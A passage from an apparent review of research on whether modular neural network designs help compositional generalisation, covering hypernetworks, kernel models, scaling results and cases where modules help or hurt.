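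Qian and colleagues expect the data needed by a network with built-in modules to grow less than exponentially with the number of inputs, but they have not measured this. They suggest that brains get their modules in a similar way. Many circuits for sensing and movement form before birth or soon after, so an animal could start learning with a division that evolved over many generations, rather than having to discover one itself. Evolution cannot try every possible division either, so this explanation still needs some pressure, such as wiring costs, to narrow the search.

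## Does modular structure help a network handle new combinations?

Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can probably understand "brown cat" without having heard the phrase before. Researchers test for this ability, called compositional generalisation, by training a network on some pairings of parts and then giving it new pairings of the same parts. For example, a network might learn to name red squares, red circles and blue squares, and then have to name a blue circle.

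A learner can answer correctly in training without being able to handle new combinations. Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, discuss the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised 100 separate meanings. If both then learn one sentence with a new name, only the first speaker will understand the other nine sentences that use that name.

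Modules look well suited to handling new combinations, since one could process colour and another shape. In earlier sections, researchers recombined extracted sub-networks by hand, but here the network has to combine the parts itself. In this section, "long-range" describes generalisation, not connection length. Most tests use new combinations of familiar values, and only a few use values outside the training range.

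### Predicting the missing half of a surface

Qian and colleagues trained networks to compute the height of a bell-shaped surface,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=e^{-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$$

inside a circle of radius 1. They trained only on points where the two inputs have the same sign, which fill two opposite quarters of the circle, and tested on the other two quarters. The networks therefore saw $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.5$ in training, but never together.

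The study compared three designs. The first was modular, with a separate channel of units for each input and later layers that combined the two channels. The second was fully connected, with the same number of units and layers. The third, a "bottleneck" network, had the same shape as the modular one, but both inputs fed the whole first hidden layer.

The modular network was almost as accurate in the unseen quarters as in the ones it had trained on. The other two networks fitted the training quarters but made much larger errors in the unseen ones. The surface depends only on the sum of two squares, and each channel had learned a parabola for its input, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. That parabola remains correct whatever the sign of the other input.

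Qian and colleagues found the same pattern with functions built from random sine waves, and with training and test points in scattered patches. They also varied how much of the circle the training data covered. The modular network usually learned the right surface once the data covered half of the circle, whereas the others improved gradually and came close only when the data covered almost all of it.

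Even the modular network failed in two or three runs out of 20, when it found a different surface that fitted the training data equally well. In the simplest version of this solution, each channel squares its input but keeps the sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5) the total is 0.5, at (−0.5, −0.5) it is −0.5, and both give the correct height of 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5) the two channels cancel, and the network gives a height of 1. The training data could not rule this out because the two inputs never had opposite signs. Qian and colleagues left out the five best and five worst runs when they averaged the errors in this comparison, so the averages exclude these failures.

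The channels must also compute the functions intended for them, since a network could pass the inputs straight through and leave the computation to the shared layers. Qian and colleagues checked this on the earlier four-function task, with three shared layers after the channels. The shared layers did part of the computation when the channels were one layer deep. Channels with at least two layers learned the four functions themselves, and adding shared layers did not change this.

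These are strong results for compositional generalisation, but the designers always gave each input its own channel, which was the right division for the task. Each input value was also familiar on its own, so the experiments don't show that the modular network would be accurate at $x_1=5$ after training on values between −1 and 1.

### Why ordinary networks partly memorise

The fully connected network failed even though it could have represented the right surface. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examines why training goes wrong when a network can get the same answers by following a rule or by memorising.

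Jarvis and colleagues defined a family of datasets that vary in the number of features and the number and strength of the labels. One of the simplest has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The input contains three numbers, each 1 or −1, for the object's features, and a label unit that is active only for that object. The output combines left or right turns that depend on the features with a unique action for each object, which the network can only memorise.

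The features vary in only three independent ways, so a learner that considers only the features can work out the turns from three suitable objects. Three objects picked at random are suitable 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. A learner that has to learn the whole task needs all eight, because each object has its own label and action. Jarvis and colleagues therefore define systematic generalisation as learning the simpler part of a task separately from the rest.

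They worked out exactly how deep linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs, learn these datasets by gradient descent from small random weights. An ordinary, fully connected network never learned the simpler part separately. Whenever the features of an object are present, so is its label, and training strengthens the connections from both.

The effect is easy to calculate when the training objects are balanced, meaning that no feature predicts another. The share of each turn that comes from the features is

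$$\frac{n}{n+kr^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of training objects, $k$ is the number of label units for each object and $r$ is their strength. If a network trains on four of the eight objects, with one label each of strength 1, the share is 4/5. A new object's label has no trained connections, so the network outputs 0.8 where the right answer is 1. With three labels per object, it outputs 0.57.

Jarvis and colleagues state their result as an impossibility for every dataset in the family. But their definition counts any reliance on the labels as a failure. An output of 0.8 still has the right sign, so a network that only had to choose between left and right would choose correctly.

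They then divided the network into modules. When the turns and the memorised actions had separate hidden layers that both received the whole input, the labels still influenced the turns. The turns became fully systematic only when one module received just the features and produced just the turns. Adding any of the labels or memorised actions to that module brought the problem back.

This condition is hard to meet outside a toy dataset. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module intended to recognise the colour red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, the module might learn to detect the Ferrari logo instead, and then fail to recognise a red ball.

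Jarvis and colleagues also tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits side by side, which together form a number from 0 to 999. The network had to name each digit and also classify the full number as one of 1,000 categories. In an ordinary convolutional network, learning the 1,000 categories interfered with learning the digits. When they split the network into two halves, one for each kind of answer, the error on the digits fell to nearly zero on both training and test images. Both halves still received the whole image, so only the outputs were separated, which was not enough in the linear theory. It may have been enough here because no single input unit identifies an image.

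### Do networks assign modules correctly by themselves?

If designers don't know the right division, the network has to find it in training. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to find out how often this works. In the simplest version of their task, the input is two numbers and a rule. The answer is a weighted sum of the numbers, and each rule has its own weights. There were between 2 and 32 rules. They compared four designs:

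| Design | What decides which module handles an input |
|---|---|
| Single network | Nothing, since there are no modules |
| Modules with free routing | Training, using the numbers and the rule |
| Modules routed by rule | Training, using the rule alone |
| Assigned modules | The designers, who give each rule its own module |

The modular designs always had as many modules as there were rules. Assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Modules with free routing usually beat the single network, but often only slightly.

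Training often assigned rules to modules badly. With four rules, for instance, one module might handle two of them while another was never active. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse, and it got worse as they added rules. There was somewhat less collapse when the routing could depend only on the rule, so irrelevant information in the routing input is only part of the problem.

Mittal and colleagues also tested the models on inputs spread more widely than those in training and, for recurrent and attention-based models, on sequences of a different length. These tests measure something closer to long-range generalisation than to the handling of new pairings. Modular designs generally did better on them too, and designs with assigned modules again did best.

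There are two reasons for caution about the size of the differences. Mittal and colleagues trained the models on fresh data at every step, so the study doesn't test whether modules help when data are scarce. They also used the same generic training settings for all the models instead of tuning each design, and those settings may have suited some designs better than others.

### Which combinations a network has to see

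In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the input always stated the rule. In a harder version of the problem, the learner sees only examples and has to work out which parts they have in common. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, asked when this is possible. They used hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. A hypernetwork, the "teacher", has a pool of $M$ modules, each of which is a full set of weights. For each task it adds up a few of them:

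$$W=\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m\Theta_m$$

Here $\Theta_m$ is the $m$th module, and $z_m$ is how much of it the task uses, which is zero for most modules. A second hypernetwork, the "student", sees examples of each task but not the values of $z$. Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the student's modules will match the teacher's (up to a linear mixture of them) under three main conditions:

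1. Every module appears in at least one training task.
2. The training tasks link all the modules together. If A appears only with B, and C only with D, the student might put its hidden units in one order for the first pair and another order for the second. It would then do both tasks perfectly, but adding A to C would combine the wrong units.
3. The student is not much larger than the teacher. If it had a module for every training task, it could store each task separately and never learn what they share.

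When these conditions hold, the number of combinations needed grows in proportion to the number of modules. With 16 modules taken three at a time, there are 560 possible combinations, so the saving can be large.

In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks did well on combinations they had not seen, even when the hypernetwork was nonlinear and its form did not match the teacher's. Two standard non-modular methods, ANIL and MAML, failed. Both learn a shared network and then adjust it to each task, ANIL by changing only the output weights and MAML by changing all of them. As the second condition predicts, hypernetworks also failed when each training task used a single module, because nothing linked the modules.

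The third condition was less strict in practice than in the theorem. Students slightly larger than the teacher learned best. When modules were either on or off, students with more than eight times as many hidden units as the teacher, or more than twice as many modules, recovered the modules less well. Even students that could handle new combinations had trouble when a test task combined more modules than any training task had.

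*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests a hypernetwork on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles that involve transforming short rows of coloured cells. The hypernetwork reads a few solved examples and produces a specialist network for that kind of puzzle. In one test, it had learned to mirror a row and to fill in cells as separate tasks, and then had to do both in turn. Giving it a label for each task improved its results on familiar kinds of puzzle but worsened them on new combinations. This resembles the problem in Jarvis and colleagues' datasets, where labels let the network memorise. There was also less clear evidence of fully correct answers on new combinations than on entirely new transformations, so the hypernetwork had not simply learned to join two known operations.

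### What a network can do without modules

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a learner can do without modules. They studied kernel models, in which training changes only the final weights. These models closely approximate very wide networks whose hidden units hardly change in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

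They proved that the output for a new input is always a sum. The model adds a value for each part, plus a value for each smaller combination of parts that it saw in training. For a new pair of parts, this leaves

$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$$

Models of this kind can learn to add numbers represented by symbols, since the answer is itself a sum. They can also learn some rules that depend on context. Suppose the task is to sort fruit by colour on weekdays and by size at weekends. The model can learn one value for "weekday and red" and another for "weekend and large". It can then sort a large red fruit on any day, even if it has never seen one.

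But they can't learn to recognise which items belong to the same group from examples of pairs. Suppose that A and B are in one group and D and E in another, that the right answer is 1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise, and that the pairs AB, DE, AE and DB are all new. The model's outputs for AB and DE add up to

$$f_1(A)+f_2(B)+f_1(D)+f_2(E)$$

which is also the total for AE and DB. The right answers add up to 2 for the first two pairs and −2 for the others, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. More training on other pairs cannot help, because the limit comes from the form of the sum.

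Kernel models can also fail on tasks that a sum could solve. Suppose that a model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and that its training pairs all contain at least one number from a small set of $p$ numbers whose average is zero. If a share $S$ of the model's representation describes each number and the remaining $1-2S$ describes the exact pair, its answers for new pairs are too small by the factor

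$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

If $S$ is 0.4 and every training pair contains a zero, $p$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.67, so the model's answer to 3 + 1 is 2.67. If the training pairs draw on three numbers, $m$ rises to 0.86 and the answer becomes 3.43. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Training spreads the answer over all the available units, including those that respond only to one exact pair and so contribute nothing to a new one. The object labels of Jarvis and colleagues caused the same kind of shrinkage. Separate modules for the two numbers would prevent it, because no unit would respond to the pair, so $S$ would be 0.5 and $m$ exactly 1.

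Networks can also fail on new combinations by learning a shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models on a task like sorting fruit, where the context decides which of two features determines the category. In the hardest version, they left out every input whose first feature indicated category 2 and whose second indicated category 1. A model that used only the context and predicted the more common category would be right on two-thirds of the remaining data but wrong on all the missing inputs. Some kernel models learned this shortcut and scored 0% on the missing inputs, while others learned the rule and scored 100%. The outcome depended on details such as network depth and unit type.

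Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained deep networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on similar tasks with pictures of digits and objects. The networks underestimated the sums of new pairs of digits and did worse than chance on the hardest context task. The convolutional networks' sums were more accurate when the two digits were further apart, which made the networks less likely to process them as a pair. The theory therefore describes real networks quite well on these tasks. But it covers only learning with fixed features, and a network whose hidden units change substantially during training could escape some of the limits it predicts.

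### More tasks and larger networks

The strongest evidence that networks can do without built-in modules comes from *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which shares an author with the hypernetwork experiments. The study used the same kind of teacher, which adds up a few modules for each task, but trained an ordinary feedforward network that received the input and a description of the task. It then tested the network on the many tasks held out of training, which in some runs made up 99.9% of the possible tasks.

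The ordinary network succeeded when it was large enough and trained on enough tasks. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, its outputs explained at least 95% of the variation in the right answers on tasks it had never seen, whether a task was described by a list of modules, an English instruction, a scrambled code or just some examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks did better, even though they had more room to memorise.

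Redhardt and colleagues explain this by comparing how many units each kind of solution needs. They proved that a feedforward network can approximate any teacher of this kind with a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising the tasks takes exponentially more units as the combinations multiply. With enough modules, the general solution is therefore much simpler. The proof shows only that this solution exists, and no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find it.

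Scale did not remove the need for the right training tasks. The network generalised badly when a module was missing from training or when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. It also did noticeably worse when some modules were rare, though a few very common ones did no harm. Redhardt and colleagues showed that groups that never mix are a problem for every learner, modular or not, because several different teachers would produce identical training data but give different answers on the held-out tasks.

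The successful networks may have formed something like modules. Redhardt and colleagues could recover which of the teacher's modules a task used from a weighted sum of the third layer's activities, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.99. In networks that generalised badly, this information was harder to recover from the deeper layers, even when the input had listed the modules explicitly. The parts of a task therefore had their own directions in the successful networks' activity, which is a weaker form of modularity than having their own units. Redhardt and colleagues did not test whether removing some units would disable one part and spare the others.

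Four image generators showed a similar link when given prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". They succeeded more often on types of prompt whose parts were easier to read from the generators' internal activity. This relationship accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. It doesn't show that clearer internal representations cause success, because easy prompts might lead to both.

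The scaling result applies most directly to artificial tasks, where researchers know the parts and can make sure training covers them, whereas nobody has a list of the parts of ordinary text or photographs. Redhardt and colleagues also cite studies in which large models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and the gap did not close as the models grew.

Networks without designed modules also differ in how much structure they have. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. It shows that a transformer's attention step can be rewritten as a hypernetwork, in which a short code determines the operation applied between each pair of tokens. These codes can be combined in new ways, so a transformer has some of the structure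 that helped the hypernetworks.

Russin and colleagues describe another route, metalearning, in which a network trains on many small tasks and gets better at learning new ones. They argue that training a language model on a huge range of text works partly this way. If so, a language model might learn to combine familiar parts because its training text constantly requires it, even if the model's design doesn't separate those parts.

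### When modules help, make no difference or hurt

Modules help most when the designer knows the right division and training covers only a small part of the possible combinations, as in the missing quarters of the circle. A module that handles one part correctly can handle it in every combination, whereas an ordinary network must train on enough combinations that memorising them is harder than learning the rule. The benefit also grows with the number of different rules, but only if each module gets the right one.

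With few rules, a single network often did as well as the modular designs of Mittal and colleagues, and sometimes better. Modules also made little difference in a small-scale test on translation. Some translation systems have separate components for different languages, joined by a "bridge" layer meant to give all languages a common representation. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) compares modular systems with and without a bridge, using the same amount of computation for each. The bridge never clearly improved performance. In most cases, an ordinary transformer did as well as the best modular system or better. The only modular design that beat it had one encoder for all languages and a separate decoder for each.

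Modules can hurt when training leaves out one of the parts. Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks did much better than ANIL and MAML when every module appeared in training, but fell below both when one was missing. They also tested an agent in a simulated maze, where it had to walk to an object in one of four quarters and perform an action. When training left out goals in one quarter, accuracy fell more for the hypernetworks than for the non-modular methods. This is probably because a hypernetwork represents every new task as a mixture of the modules it has learned, which works badly if the task needs something else.

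Dividing a network into the wrong modules can be worse than not dividing it at all. A network that handles each part separately and then only adds up the results works well for adding numbers, but it can't follow a rule that changes with the day, just as the single output unit couldn't in the earlier banana example. On such a rule it fails even on its training examples, which an ordinary network with enough units could memorise.
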